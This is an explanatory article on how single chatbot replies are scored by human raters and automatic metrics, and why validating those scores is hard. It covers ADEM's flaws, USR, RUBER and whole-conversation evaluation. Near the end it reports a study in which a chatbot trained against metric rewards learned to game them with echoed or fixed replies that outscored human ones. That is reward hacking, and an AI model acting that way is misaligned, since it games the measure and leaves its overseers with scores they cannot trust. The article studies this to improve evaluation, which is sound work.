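# Scoring single chatbot replies: why human and automatic ratings are hard to validate

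## What it means to score one chatbot reply, and to validate the score

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject and has no fixed task whose completion anyone could check. Its developers need to know whether a new version talks better than the old one. A common method is single-turn reply scoring, in which researchers stop an existing conversation at some point, show a person one possible next reply, and ask them to score it without continuing the conversation.

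Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers also write metrics, which are programs that score a reply without a human rater. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) describes how developers usually rely on metrics while choosing a model's design and settings, and pay for human ratings only at the end. That works only if the metric's scores follow the human ones. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) uses the term "validation study" for a study that checks this by correlating the two sets of scores. Researchers disagree about how much such a study can prove, and some would rather judge whole conversations.

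### The procedure

Yeh and colleagues set the task out formally. There is a context *c*, which is the conversation so far, and a candidate reply *r*, which a person or a model may have produced. Sometimes there is also a reference reply *g*, a human reply to the same context that serves for comparison. A metric is a function *f*(*c*, *r*, *g*) → *s* that returns a score *s*; if it uses only *c* and *r*, it is reference-free. The human rater does a parallel job, (*c*, *r*) → *q*, where *q* is the mark. In practice a validation study runs roughly like this:

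1. Choose some existing conversations and cut each one off. Whatever comes before the cut is the context.
2. Collect candidate replies to each context, usually by running several models and often by adding a human reply. All the replies in one study, with their sources and proportions, make up its candidate pool.
3. Show each context and reply to several people and ask for a mark, typically from 1 to 5.
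4. Drop the raters whose marks bear little relation to everyone else's, and average the rest.
5. Run the metric on the same replies.
6. Correlate the metric's scores with the human averages.

A single model can produce very different candidate replies, because its sampling settings, such as temperature and nucleus size, determine how its word probabilities are turned into a reply.

*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, by Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), is a well-known early example. They asked 25 volunteers from a computer science department to each rate 100 replies from Twitter conversations and 100 from technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each set of 100 covered 20 contexts, with five replies per context. A person wrote one reply, two retrieval models each picked one from a store of existing utterances, a generative model composed one, and the last was drawn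 at random from elsewhere in the data.

In an invented example, a user writes, "My sister is visiting this weekend and I have no idea what to cook." Three raters and a made-up metric score the same four candidate replies.

| Candidate reply | Marks | Average | Metric score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Does she eat meat? A roast chicken is hard to get wrong." | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0.8 |
| "Or skip the cooking and take her somewhere nice." | 4, 5, 3 | 4 | 0.3 |
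| "That sounds nice." | 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| "The museum closes at five on Mondays." | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.2 |

The metric gets the best and the worst reply right but puts a bland remark above a decent suggestion.

### Why chat is harder to score than translation or a booking

With a system that books restaurant tables, an evaluator can check whether the user got a table. PARADISE, a framework from 1997, used objective measures of this sort to estimate user satisfaction by linear regression, according to *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation* (2025). Open-domain chat has no such outcome, and the qualities that matter are broad. The *Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (2022) lists whether the conversation is engaging, interesting and coherent.

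Translation has no finished task either, but it has a source text, and good translations of one sentence tend to resemble each other, while good replies to one message may not. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller who tells an emergency operator about a break-in. The operator might ask when it happened, whether anything is missing, whether anyone is hurt or whether the burglar is still inside, or might promise to send someone. All five replies are fine, yet they share hardly any words. The survey *Challenges in Building Intelligent Open-domain Dialog Systems* (2019) names this variety as the major difficulty of evaluating open-domain chat. It is also the main reason that metrics borrowed from translation, which count shared words, work badly for chat.

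One remedy is to collect several reference replies and compare the candidate only with the closest. Gupta and colleagues write this as score(*y*, *R*) = max *d*(*y*, *r*), where *y* is the candidate, *R* the set of references and *d* any measure of similarity. In one of their examples, a diner asks for the check and a model answers that it will grab it and be right back. Human raters gave that reply an average of 5 out of 5. Its word-overlap score was 0.03 against the single original reference and 0.33 with four more references. In their data, the correlation between automatic scores and human ratings rose steeply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight. They also point out that some contexts are more open than others, so "Would you like to dance?" invites fewer answers than "What did you do yesterday?"

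Extra reference replies help an automatic metric, but human raters still have no correct answer to compare a reply against and can only judge whether it seems appropriate. Their ratings therefore need checking before anyone treats them as the standard.

### Reliability and kappa

Reliability is how consistent the ratings would be with other raters or on another day. In the cooking example, three new raters would almost certainly give the museum reply a 1 again. "That sounds nice" got a 3, a 2 and a 1, which average 2, but three new raters could easily average 3.

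*Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard model from educational testing, in which an observed score *X* is a true score *T* plus a random error *E*. Reliability is the share of the variance in *X* that comes from *T*. If true differences between the rated items contribute a variance of 0.8 and random error contributes 0.2, reliability is 0.8. Random errors tend to cancel over repeated measurements, which is why studies average the scores of several raters.

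Kappa measures agreement between raters beyond what chance would produce. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a medical case that carries over directly. Two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart recordings into normal and abnormal and agree on 17 of them, or 85%. One obstetrician labels 30% of the recordings abnormal, the other 45%. If both had handed out labels at random at those rates, they would still have agreed 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 52% of the time. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

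κ = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The calculation is the same if the labels are "good reply" and "bad reply". For ratings from 1 to 5, there is a weighted version in which a four-point gap counts as a worse disagreement than a one-point gap.

Raters can agree only moderately with one another and still produce very stable average scores. Liu and colleagues dropped two raters whose kappa with the others was below 0.2, and the median kappa was about 0.55. When they randomly split the raters into two halves, the rank correlation between the halves' scores was about 0.95 on both datasets. Kappa compares one person with another, whereas each half's scores pool the opinions of about a dozen people.

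### Validity

Validity is how well ratings measure what they are meant to measure. Suppose every rater gives longer replies higher marks, whatever the content. Their agreement, measured by kappa, would be excellent, and a repeat study would give the same result, but the marks would be measuring length. Xiao and colleagues call this systematic error, and averaging over more raters does not remove it.

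Researchers can gather several kinds of evidence for validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ask, among other things, whether the test items cover all the important aspects of what is measured, whether the test resembles real use, and whether its scores predict later performance. They reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of this kind.

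A metric's correlation with human marks is also evidence of its validity, but only if the marks themselves have already been validated. Xiao and colleagues call this kind of evidence concurrent validity. If the raters rewarded length, a metric that counts words will correlate well with their marks. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) argues that current work using language models to label text has the same problem, because validation typically stops once the model's labels match the human ones, and a match does not establish that either captures the intended concept.

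### Correlation, by reply and by system

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1:

*r* = Σ(*x* − x̄)(*y* − ȳ) / √[Σ(*x* − x̄)² · Σ(*y* − ȳ)²]

In the cooking example, the human averages deviate from their mean of 3 by +2, +1, −1 and −2. The metric scores deviate from their mean of 0.45 by +0.35, −0.15, +0.05 and −0.25. The products of the paired deviations sum to 1.00, and the square root in the denominator is 1.45, so *r* is 0.69.

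Spearman correlation applies the same idea to ranks and ignores the distances between scores. The metric swapped only the two middle replies, so Spearman is 0.80. If it had scored the four replies 1.0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, the order would have been perfect and Spearman would be 1, but Pearson would be 0.84 because the points would not lie on a line. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity*, an article on medical measurement, warns that one or two outliers can also shift Pearson severely.

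Both coefficients can describe two quite different comparisons. Reply-level correlation asks how closely metric scores follow human marks across individual replies. System-level correlation first averages everything for each chatbot and then compares the averages. Take three invented chatbots with two replies each:

| Chatbot | Human marks | Human average | Metric scores | Metric average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
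| P | 2, 4 | 3 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q | 3, 5 | 4 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.4 |
| R | 1, 3 | 2 | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The system-level Pearson correlation is 1, but the reply-level correlation is −0.2 because the metric gives each chatbot's worse reply the higher score. Someone could use this metric to rank these three chatbots, but would do better without it when filtering out bad replies.

Gaps in real data can be nearly as wide. On one rated dataset, Yeh and colleagues found that METEOR, a word-matching metric from translation, had a Pearson correlation of 0.34 with human marks at reply level and 0.94 at system level. The higher figure is less reliable than it looks because it is based on only a handful of averages. In another of their datasets, which had replies from only two systems, every metric had a system-level correlation of exactly +1 or −1, because two points always lie on a line. *Personalization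 and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (2026) also advises caution with correlations of system rankings, which it considers less informative than correlations on individual annotations, especially when the systems are close in quality.

Researchers still validate evaluators this way. *SKG-Eval* (2026) treats correlating an evaluator's scores with aggregated human ratings as standard practice, both for single turns and for whole sessions. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) did this for an LLM judge, a large language model instructed to score replies. On 50 human-annotated samples, Claude Opus 4.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.34 for intentionality and 0.35 for style. *DRE* (2025), on three other datasets, reports correlations above 0.6 for most metrics built on large language models. Ranking evaluators by such figures could mislead. In *The Illusion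 of a Perfect Metric*, Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers had first validated a range of text metrics and found the results not directly comparable, because the studies differed in task, dataset, type of correlation and level.

### From a correlation to a claim about chatbots

When a metric correlates well with the average ratings in a study, people usually want to conclude that it can distinguish a better chatbot from a worse one. To conclude this, they have to assume that the ratings are reliable, that the rated replies resemble those the metric will score later, and that the quality of replies is related to the quality of conversations.

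Unreliable ratings limit how strongly any metric can correlate with them. Xiao and colleagues give the classical result that the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the human averages have a reliability of 0.64, even a metric with no random error of its own cannot correlate with them above 0.8. A low correlation may therefore mean a bad metric or noisy raters, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

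Ensuring that the rated replies resemble later ones is harder. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that an instrument that is valid enough in one context may not be in another, and that how researchers sample their data determines what the scores generalise to. The figures from Yeh and colleagues support this. USR, a reference-free metric, reached a reply-level correlation of 0.50 on one dataset and 0.06 on another from the same research group. The range of quality among the rated replies also matters. Liu and colleagues chose their five sources because together they covered that range almost evenly, from human replies down to random utterances. A developer comparing two good chatbots will see a much narrower range, and Yeh and colleagues note that replies are easier to tell apart when the systems that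 produced them differ greatly in quality.

The procedure is least able to test the assumption about conversations. In most of the datasets that Yeh and colleagues assembled, the contexts are conversations between humans, and in several they are only one or two utterances long. A chatbot rated this way always starts from somebody else's sensible dialogue. If it tends to repeat a question every few turns, or to forget by evening what the user said about the sister that morning, those habits never appear in the context, and each reply can still get a 5.

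## The case for scoring replies one at a time, and what happened to ADEM

### Reasons for scoring single replies

In the late 2010s, most human evaluations of open-domain chatbots were of single replies. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (Finch and Choi, 2020) surveyed 20 papers published since 2018. Raters judged one reply to a fixed excerpt of conversation in 16 of them, and talked to the chatbot before judging it in only two.

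The obvious reason to score replies one at a time is that it takes less work. A rater can read a few lines and give a mark without having to hold a conversation first. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, describes a conversational test with 100 conversations per model, each 14 to 28 turns long. That test needs another 100 conversations for every new version of the model, while a single-reply test can reuse the same list of contexts.

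Reusing the contexts also makes comparisons fairer. In free conversation, one chatbot may get a talkative user with an easy subject and another a user who gives very short answers. ChatEval, the platform behind *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020), avoids this by showing raters two systems' replies to the same context and asking which is better, or whether they tie. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020), a review of the field, says such tests have the simplicity of an A/B test but cannot catch a model that repeats itself from turn to turn. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* notes that fixed contexts may suit comparisons between models, but that the outcome depends on how researchers chose the contexts.

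Scoring replies one at a time also helps a developer find the bad ones. When a conversation with ten chatbot replies gets a low score, any of the ten may be at fault, but a developer can read a single low-scoring reply in its context and usually see what went wrong.

Finally, developers need to evaluate models quickly. Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) argued in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test* that people should always evaluate dialogue models, but that paying them to test every combination of settings is too expensive. Their metric, ADEM, scored 616 replies in under three minutes on a graphics card.

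Lowe and colleagues assumed that a good chatbot is one whose replies people rate as highly appropriate. They conceded that this definition probably misses part of what chatbots are for, but argued that chatbots in 2017 often produced inappropriate replies, so measuring appropriateness was enough to make progress. That argument was reasonable at the time, but it gets weaker as chatbots improve, because appropriateness cannot distinguish between systems when nearly all their replies are appropriate.

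### Word overlap fails on chat

Researchers needed a new metric because the existing ones had just failed a test. Liu and colleagues had used their 2016 ratings of Twitter and Ubuntu replies to check the metrics that chatbot researchers were borrowing from translation and summarisation. The best known was BLEU, which counts how many of the candidate's word sequences also occur in the reference reply and penalises candidates that are too short. BLEU-2 counts single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 counts sequences of up to four words. ROUGE, from summarisation, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both replies, even if other words come in between.

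These are the reply-level Pearson correlations with human marks. The last column comes from a reanalysis that Lowe and colleagues published a year later.

| Metric | Ubuntu | Twitter | Twitter, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| BLEU-3 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| ROUGE | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.01 |

With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be unlikely to be due to chance. No metric came close to that on Ubuntu. On Twitter, BLEU-2 seemed partly successful, and metrics that compare word vectors, which treat words with similar meanings as near matches, reached 0.18 to 0.20.

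There was already a sign that something was wrong with the BLEU-2 figure. It fell from 0.39 to 0.13 when Liu and colleagues deleted punctuation and very common words, which carry little of a reply's meaning. The software that prepared the data for one of the chatbots had left a speaker marker at the start of every utterance. BLEU treats such a marker as a word, so two replies that open with the same marker and then the same word share a two-word sequence. Once Lowe and colleagues removed the markers, none of the word-overlap correlations differed significantly from zero. The error had inflated the correlations, so correcting it strengthened the 2016 paper's conclusion.

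In the same study, the average-vector metric's scores on Ubuntu had no significant correlation with human marks, yet they averaged 0.580 for one neural chatbot and 0.130 for another, with a margin of error of 0.003. A developer might take that gap as a sign that the metric measured quality. The study also found that BLEU-1 was sensitive to length. On Twitter, it averaged 0.17 for candidates close in length to the reference reply and 0.10 for the rest, while the human marks for the two groups were almost equal.

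Liu and colleagues suggested training a model on human ratings, with the context as one of its inputs. They also said that learning to judge replies might be no easier than learning to write them, in which case researchers would always need human evaluation. Several of the same people then built ADEM.

### How ADEM works

ADEM (automatic dialogue evaluation model) takes a context, a reference reply and a candidate reply, and predicts the score from 1 to 5 that a person would give the candidate.

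It first turns each of the three texts into a vector, a list of numbers. The network that does this, the encoder, came from a chatbot that Lowe and colleagues had trained to predict the next utterance in a conversation. Contexts that lead to similar replies should therefore get similar vectors. The vectors had 2,000 numbers each, which the researchers compressed to 50. With **c** for the context, **g** for the reference reply and **r** for the candidate, the score is

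score = (**c**ᵀ*M***r** + **g**ᵀ*N***r** − α) / β

The first term measures how well the candidate matches the context, and the second measures how well it matches the reference. *M* and *N* are learned matrices, and the constants α and β bring the result into the range 1 to 5.

In an invented example with two-number vectors, *M* and *N* leave the vectors unchanged, α is −6, β is 3, **c** is (2, 1) and **g** is (1, 2). A candidate at (1, 1) scores 3 on each match, which gives (3 + 3 + 6) / 3 = 4. A candidate at (−1, 0) scores −2 and −1, which gives (−2 − 1 + 6) / 3 = 1.

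Before training, *M* and *N* left the vectors unchanged, and the scores had a correlation of about zero with human marks. Training adjusted the two matrices, but not the encoder, to reduce the squared difference between predicted and human marks, with a penalty on large values. The two 50-by-50 matrices contain 5,000 adjustable numbers, which were fitted on 2,872 rated replies.

The full dataset had 4,104 replies to 1,026 Twitter contexts, four replies to each. Two came from retrieval systems, one that matched words (TF-IDF) and a neural network called the Dual Encoder. A third came from HRED, a neural network that composes its own replies. Crowdworkers wrote a new reply for the fourth, because the original reply served as the reference and ADEM was supposed to learn to compare the two. Other crowdworkers then rated the replies, and the researchers excluded raters who failed attention checks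 or agreed too little with the rest. They collected only one rating per reply to cover as many replies as possible on a fixed budget.

Reply length was also a problem because, according to Lowe and colleagues, people tend to give higher marks to short replies, which are often generic and so fit almost any context. They support this with a correlation of 0.27 between length and human score. A positive correlation would mean that longer replies got higher marks, so they presumably reported only its size. To stop ADEM from relying on length, they grouped the training replies by length and mark, then sampled some groups more heavily to try to remove the link between the two.

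### Results on familiar systems

On 616 test replies to contexts that were not in the training data, ADEM's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.436 with human scores, compared with 0.120 for BLEU-2 and 0.147 for ROUGE, which both measure word overlap. Human raters gave 237 of the test replies a 4 or a 5. With all three metrics on a common scale, BLEU-2 and ROUGE both gave very low scores to more than half of these 237 replies, and ADEM scored 60 of those low-scored replies above 4.

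ADEM's correlation of 0.436 with the human marks means that its scores accounted for about a fifth (0.19) of the variance in those marks. Some of the rest is noise, since each mark came from a single person. The median kappa between raters was 0.63. If we treat that as a rough estimate of the reliability of one rating, even a perfect metric could only have reached a correlation of about 0.79, far higher than ADEM's. The size of ADEM's lead is also slightly uncertain, because another table in the same paper lists 0.395 for ADEM trained on all the data, with no explanation of the difference.

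A version of ADEM that used only the context reached 0.363, and one that used only the reference reply reached 0.360, so the reference was less important than one might expect.

The system-level result was much more striking. Lowe and colleagues averaged ADEM's scores and the human marks for each of the four sources and found a correlation of 0.954 between the averages (*p* = 0.046). With only four points and no real relationship, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely under the usual assumptions, so the *p*-value is one minus the size of the correlation. A result of 0.954 only just passes the conventional 5% threshold. BLEU-4's correlation of −0.536 is compatible with chance, despite its size.

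The four averages are also limited because all four sources had supplied training data, whereas a developer wants to score a new chatbot.

### Leaving out one source

Lowe and colleagues recognised this and ran a test. They removed all replies from one source, trained ADEM on the other three, and repeated this for each source in turn. As a baseline they also trained ADEM with a random quarter of the data missing. The Pearson correlations were:

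| Missing from training | All test replies | Test replies from the missing source |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.409 | 0.196 |
| Dual Encoder | 0.373 | 0.027 |
| HRED | 0.396 | 0.148 |
| Humans | 0.298 | 0.148 |
| *Average of the four* | 0.369 | 0.130 |
| A random quarter | 0.384 | not reported |

The paper concludes that ADEM generalises to every source except the Dual Encoder. The middle column seems to support this, since removing a whole source from the training data lowers performance hardly more on average than removing a random quarter. But three quarters of the replies behind those figures come from sources that were still in the training data, so a failure on the removed source can affect the figures only to a limited extent.

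Only the right-hand column resembles a developer's situation, and its average is 0.130. At the 5% level, only the TF-IDF result is significant by Pearson correlation, while the results for TF-IDF and human replies are both significant by rank correlation.

ADEM's lower correlation on a new system does not by itself show that it loses two thirds of its accuracy there, because the two columns differ in two ways. The replies in the right-hand column come from an unfamiliar source, and they all come from that one source. The full test set runs from poor retrieved replies to good human ones, while the replies of any single system cover a narrower range of quality. Correlations fall when the range narrows, even if the metric is exactly as accurate as before, because the errors stay the same size while the differences it has to detect get smaller.

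A standard formula estimates how much this matters. If the correlation over the full range is *r*, and the spread of human marks shrinks to a fraction *u* of what it was, the new correlation is

*r*′ = *ur* / √(1 − *r*² + *u*²*r*²)

Halving the spread of the marks would lower a correlation of 0.384 to about 0.20. For a narrower spread alone to lower it to 0.130, the spread would have to shrink to less than a third of its original size. That seems too much for marks on a five-point scale, so the narrower spread probably explains a good part of the drop but not all of it.

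Even so, we can't attribute the rest to unfamiliarity. The formula assumes that ADEM's scores follow quality as well within a source as between sources. If ADEM's scores depended partly on which source a reply came from, the correlation within each source would have been low even with that source in the training data. A later section explains how pooling sources produces this effect. The control needed to isolate the effect of a new source is missing from the bottom right of the table. It would show how ADEM, trained on a random three quarters of the data, did on HRED replies alone, on human replies alone and so on, for comparison with the figures above it.

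### Lowe's retrospective

In 2019 Lowe criticised the ADEM paper in a retrospective on the site ML Retrospectives. The paper had won a best paper award at ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, and many researchers had cited it. But to Lowe's knowledge, nobody had used ADEM to evaluate a dialogue system, and Lowe now considered its ability to generalise "quite poor".

One reason was a message from a student who had tried ADEM on 84 hand-made replies in seven groups. Four of the groups combined relevance with length, and ADEM's mean scores for them were:

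| Length of reply | Relevant to the context | Irrelevant to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Long | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The original human replies averaged 3.1. General remarks averaged 2.9, and so did a group that the student called "trash".

Among long replies, ADEM gave the relevant ones somewhat higher scores. Among short replies, relevance made no difference, and irrelevant ones scored on average 0.4 higher than the original human reply. The sample is small, and Lowe notes that it does not represent ordinary Twitter data. Lowe's guess about the trash was that ADEM had a limited vocabulary, so strange words would have reached the encoder as a generic symbol for an unknown word.

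Lowe traced the preference for short replies to the crowdworkers who wrote the human candidates. According to the 2017 paper, the instructions asked for longer replies. But the pay was low, there was no bonus for length, and Lowe believes that a small group of workers wrote most of the replies as fast as they could. Human replies got the highest marks in the dataset and tended to be short, so a metric could do well in training by rewarding brevity, as ADEM did in early experiments. Lowe thinks the resampling probably did not fully fix this problem.

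This kind of bias can go unnoticed in a validation study. The test replies came from the same crowdworkers and the same three systems as the training replies, so a preference for short replies would have raised ADEM's correlation on the test set too. Detecting the bias would require replies collected differently.

Before publishing ADEM, Lowe and colleagues tried it on the Twitter and Ubuntu data from 2016. Lowe later wrote in a retrospective that it "didn't correlate with human judgements at all" on either. They had expected this for Ubuntu, with its technical vocabulary, but not for Twitter. At the time they attributed it to differences in data collection and in the raters, who had been computer science students in 2016 and were now crowdworkers. They left the result out of the paper. Lowe later wrote that it should have been a red flag and that the paper should have mentioned it.

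This is the most damaging result, because the two Twitter datasets were so similar. Both had replies from TF-IDF, the Dual Encoder, HRED and people. The older dataset also included random utterances, which should have made a high correlation easier to get by widening the range of quality. It had only 100 replies, but a metric whose true correlation is around 0.44 would rarely score below 0.2 in a sample of that size, let alone near zero. Some difference in how the researchers gathered the replies and ratings, perhaps in the length of the human replies, was enough to make the correlation disappear.

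The retrospective includes two smaller admissions. The paper did not disclose that its example scores were deliberately selected to show two contexts where ADEM did well and one where it did badly. Outsiders also could not check the ratings, because the researchers had forgotten to tell the crowdworkers that their data would become public, which the university's ethics board would have required for its release.

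### Reversed, jumbled and generic replies

In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested ADEM more systematically. They took Twitter conversations whose final reply had an average human rating of at least 4 out of 5, altered that reply in various ways, and compared the scores.

| Reply given to ADEM | Mean score | How often it beat the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.75 | |
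| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Words jumbled | 2.73 | 47% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Punctuation removed | 2.85 | 64% |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gave nearly the same score to a sentence and to the same sentence backwards. Repeating the context back as a reply also scored higher than the real reply, at 3.03. A chatbot that answered everything with "fantastic! how are you?" would have outscored good human replies most of the time.

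Sai and colleagues also emphasise how tightly the scores cluster, with a standard deviation of only 0.34 around the mean of 2.75 for the original replies. This is weaker evidence than the table. When the right score is hard to predict, a model trained to minimise squared error does best by guessing near the average, as Lowe and colleagues had already pointed out. Correlation ignores the scale, so clustered scores would do no harm if the good replies still scored highest.

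Their explanation for the clustering is only partly convincing. They found that ADEM's vectors for 200,000 Twitter replies pointed in broadly similar directions. They attributed this to the scoring formula, which multiplies vectors together, and cited work on other models where multiplication had that effect. But ADEM's encoder was already fixed when training on human ratings began, so the scoring formula cannot have caused the clustering.

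Their other mathematical point is correct. For a given context and reference reply, the score is a linear function of the candidate's vector. In the invented example above, the candidates at (1, 1) and (−1, 0) scored 4 and 1, so a candidate halfway between them, at (0, 0.5), must score 2.5, whatever its wording. If two good replies with different vectors both score high, any reply whose vector lies on the line between them also scores high, even if it makes no sense in the context.

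Sai and colleagues then looked for bad replies with high scores. They worked backwards from the formula to find a vector that would score above 4.5, then searched a collection of 470,000 real tweets for ones with similar vectors. The best tweets found this way scored 3.62 on average, compared with 2.75 for the original replies. Human annotators rated a sample of 250 top-scoring replies 1.9 on average.

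### Metrics trained without ratings

Many of ADEM's problems came from its ratings, which were expensive, few in number, and shaped by the habits of one group of crowdworkers. Before LLM judges became common, supporters of single-reply metrics responded mainly by training metrics without ratings, and later by dropping the reference reply as well.

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017), in *RUBER*, combined two scores. One compares the candidate with a reference reply through word vectors. The other comes from a neural network that reads only the previous message and the candidate, and estimates how well they go together. To train it, the researchers used about 1.4 million samples from a Chinese online forum. For each message, the network scores the reply that really followed and another reply picked at random, and training minimises

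*J* = max{0, Δ − *s*(true reply) + *s*(random reply)}

where *s* is the network's score and Δ is the required gap. Take the user from the cooking example, whose sister is coming to visit. Suppose the true reply, "Does she eat meat?", currently scores 0.6, a random line about museum opening hours scores 0.5, and Δ is 0.3. Then *J* is 0.2, and training pushes the two scores apart until the gap reaches 0.3. Nobody has to rate anything, because the conversation itself shows which reply is the right one.

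To validate RUBER, Tao and colleagues had nine volunteers rate replies from two chatbots. The network's scores alone had Pearson correlations of 0.43 and 0.41 with the human ratings, and averaging them with the reference-based scores raised the correlations to 0.46 and 0.45. The volunteers' ratings had average correlations of 0.49 and 0.47 with one another. RUBER's figures resemble ADEM's but are more impressive, because the researchers calculated them separately for each chatbot, so they could not have come from distinguishing a good chatbot from a bad one.

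Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, removed the reference reply altogether. Their metric starts from RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large amount of English text, which they trained further on conversations from the dataset in question. It produces two kinds of score:

- For naturalness, it hides the words of the reply one at a time and checks how probable the model finds each hidden word, given everything around it. Clumsy or ungrammatical replies contain more improbable words.
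- For relevance, it estimates the probability that the reply is the one that really followed the context, after training on true and random replies much as RUBER does.

The relevance score should also help with generic replies, which ADEM's makers had seen as a problem. "That sounds nice" follows so many messages that it appears in training both as a true reply and as a random one. The model therefore learns to give it a probability of around one half, lower than it gives a reply that fits only the context at hand.

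USR still relies a little on human ratings. Mehri and Eskenazi combined its scores into one using a regression fitted to human ratings, which captures how much weight raters give to qualities such as naturalness and interest. However, there are only a few weights, and a developer can change them.

USR's reply-level rank correlation with overall human marks was 0.42 on Topical-Chat, a set of conversations about given facts, and 0.47 on PersonaChat, where speakers play assigned characters. At system level, it put all the sources in the right order on both datasets. One dataset had five sources and the other had four, so a random ordering would be perfect once in 120 tries and once in 24, respectively. Yeh and colleagues later found a reply-level correlation of only 0.06 on another dataset, so doing without ratings did not make USR safe to use on new data.

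A network trained to reject random replies can learn to do so by checking the topic, because random replies are nearly always off topic. Its training includes few replies that are on topic but bad for another reason, such as contradicting what the speaker said earlier.

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems* (2022), Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues showed how a chatbot can exploit such gaps. They used several reference-free metrics, including USR, as the reward for training a chatbot, so it learned to produce whatever scored highest. It usually ended up copying the user's words back, giving the same reply to everything, or inserting some of the user's words into a fixed sentence. The metrics often scored these replies above human ones. Yet on ordinary replies, some of the same metrics correlated respectably with human ratings, USR most strongly.

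The two findings are compatible. A validation study samples replies that existing chatbots and people happen to produce, and very few of these repeat the user's last message, so a metric can be badly wrong about such replies without losing much correlation. When developers use the metric to choose between models, they favour whatever it overrates, and this bias grows with the number of versions they try. Mehri and Eskenazi recommended using USR alongside human evaluation to tune and select models during development, but advised against using it to claim that one system is better than another. That is close to the original case for quick feedback, but developers would still have to keep reading the highest-scoring replies.

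## The case for judging whole conversations or comparing systems directly

People who prefer to judge whole conversations point out that people talk to chatbots for many turns, and that some of a chatbot's worst habits show only after several. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) note in *ACUTE-EVAL* that a rater who sees one reply can't tell whether the model would keep repeating it. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, give contradictions as another example and argue that a conversation is more than the sum of its turns.

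Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tested several chatbots while choosing which to study in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Two of them, DukeNet and CEM, had state-of-the-art results on published tasks and wrote reasonable single replies. But when students held 30-message conversations with them, their average ratings were 1.9 and 1.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 to 4.1 for four other chatbots. Each chatbot had only about ten conversations, but an average of 1.1 means that almost everyone gave CEM the lowest mark.

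Rare faults also matter more in conversation. If a chatbot contradicts itself in 5% of its replies, and these contradictions occur independently, a conversation with 15 replies has a 54% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁵) of containing at least one.

A separate complaint is about scores as such, because one person's 4 may be another person's 3. In five user studies that Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2017) describe in *On Evaluating and Comparing Conversational Agents*, people gave several chatbots the same score out of 5 and yet had a clear order of preference among them. This is a reason to ask which of two chatbots is better, whether the rater sees single replies or whole conversations. The main designs combine these ideas differently:

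| Design | Who judges | What they judge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live rating | The person who chatted | The whole conversation | A score |
| ACUTE-Eval | An outside reader | Two whole conversations | A choice |
| Choice at every turn | The person chatting | Two or more possible replies | A choice |
| ABC-Eval | An outside reader | Every reply in a finished conversation | Yes or no for each behaviour |

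### Rating a conversation after having it

Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university competition, used live user ratings. When someone asked their Alexa device for a chat, Amazon connected them to a random, anonymous chatbot from one of the teams. Afterwards, it asked them to rate how they felt about speaking with that chatbot again, from 1 to 5 stars. Users started over a million conversations during the 2017 competition.

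Venkatesh and colleagues report that the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 on a five-point scale, where the maximum possible is about 2. With that much variation, reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 stars between two chatbots would take about 3,500 ratings of each. Amazon had hundreds of thousands of ratings, but few research groups could collect that many. The average also depended on who was rating and why. It was 3.0 across all users, 2.8 among people who had talked to the same chatbot at least twice, and 2.4 among people recruited to judge how engaging the chatbots were.

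Crowdworkers are easier to find than Alexa users, but organisers of earlier competitions had discarded their live ratings because so many of the conversations were senseless, offensive or not what the instructions asked for. Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, set out to fix this with the following procedure:

1. A crowdworker talks to six chatbots in random order, choosing the topic and typing at least ten messages to each.
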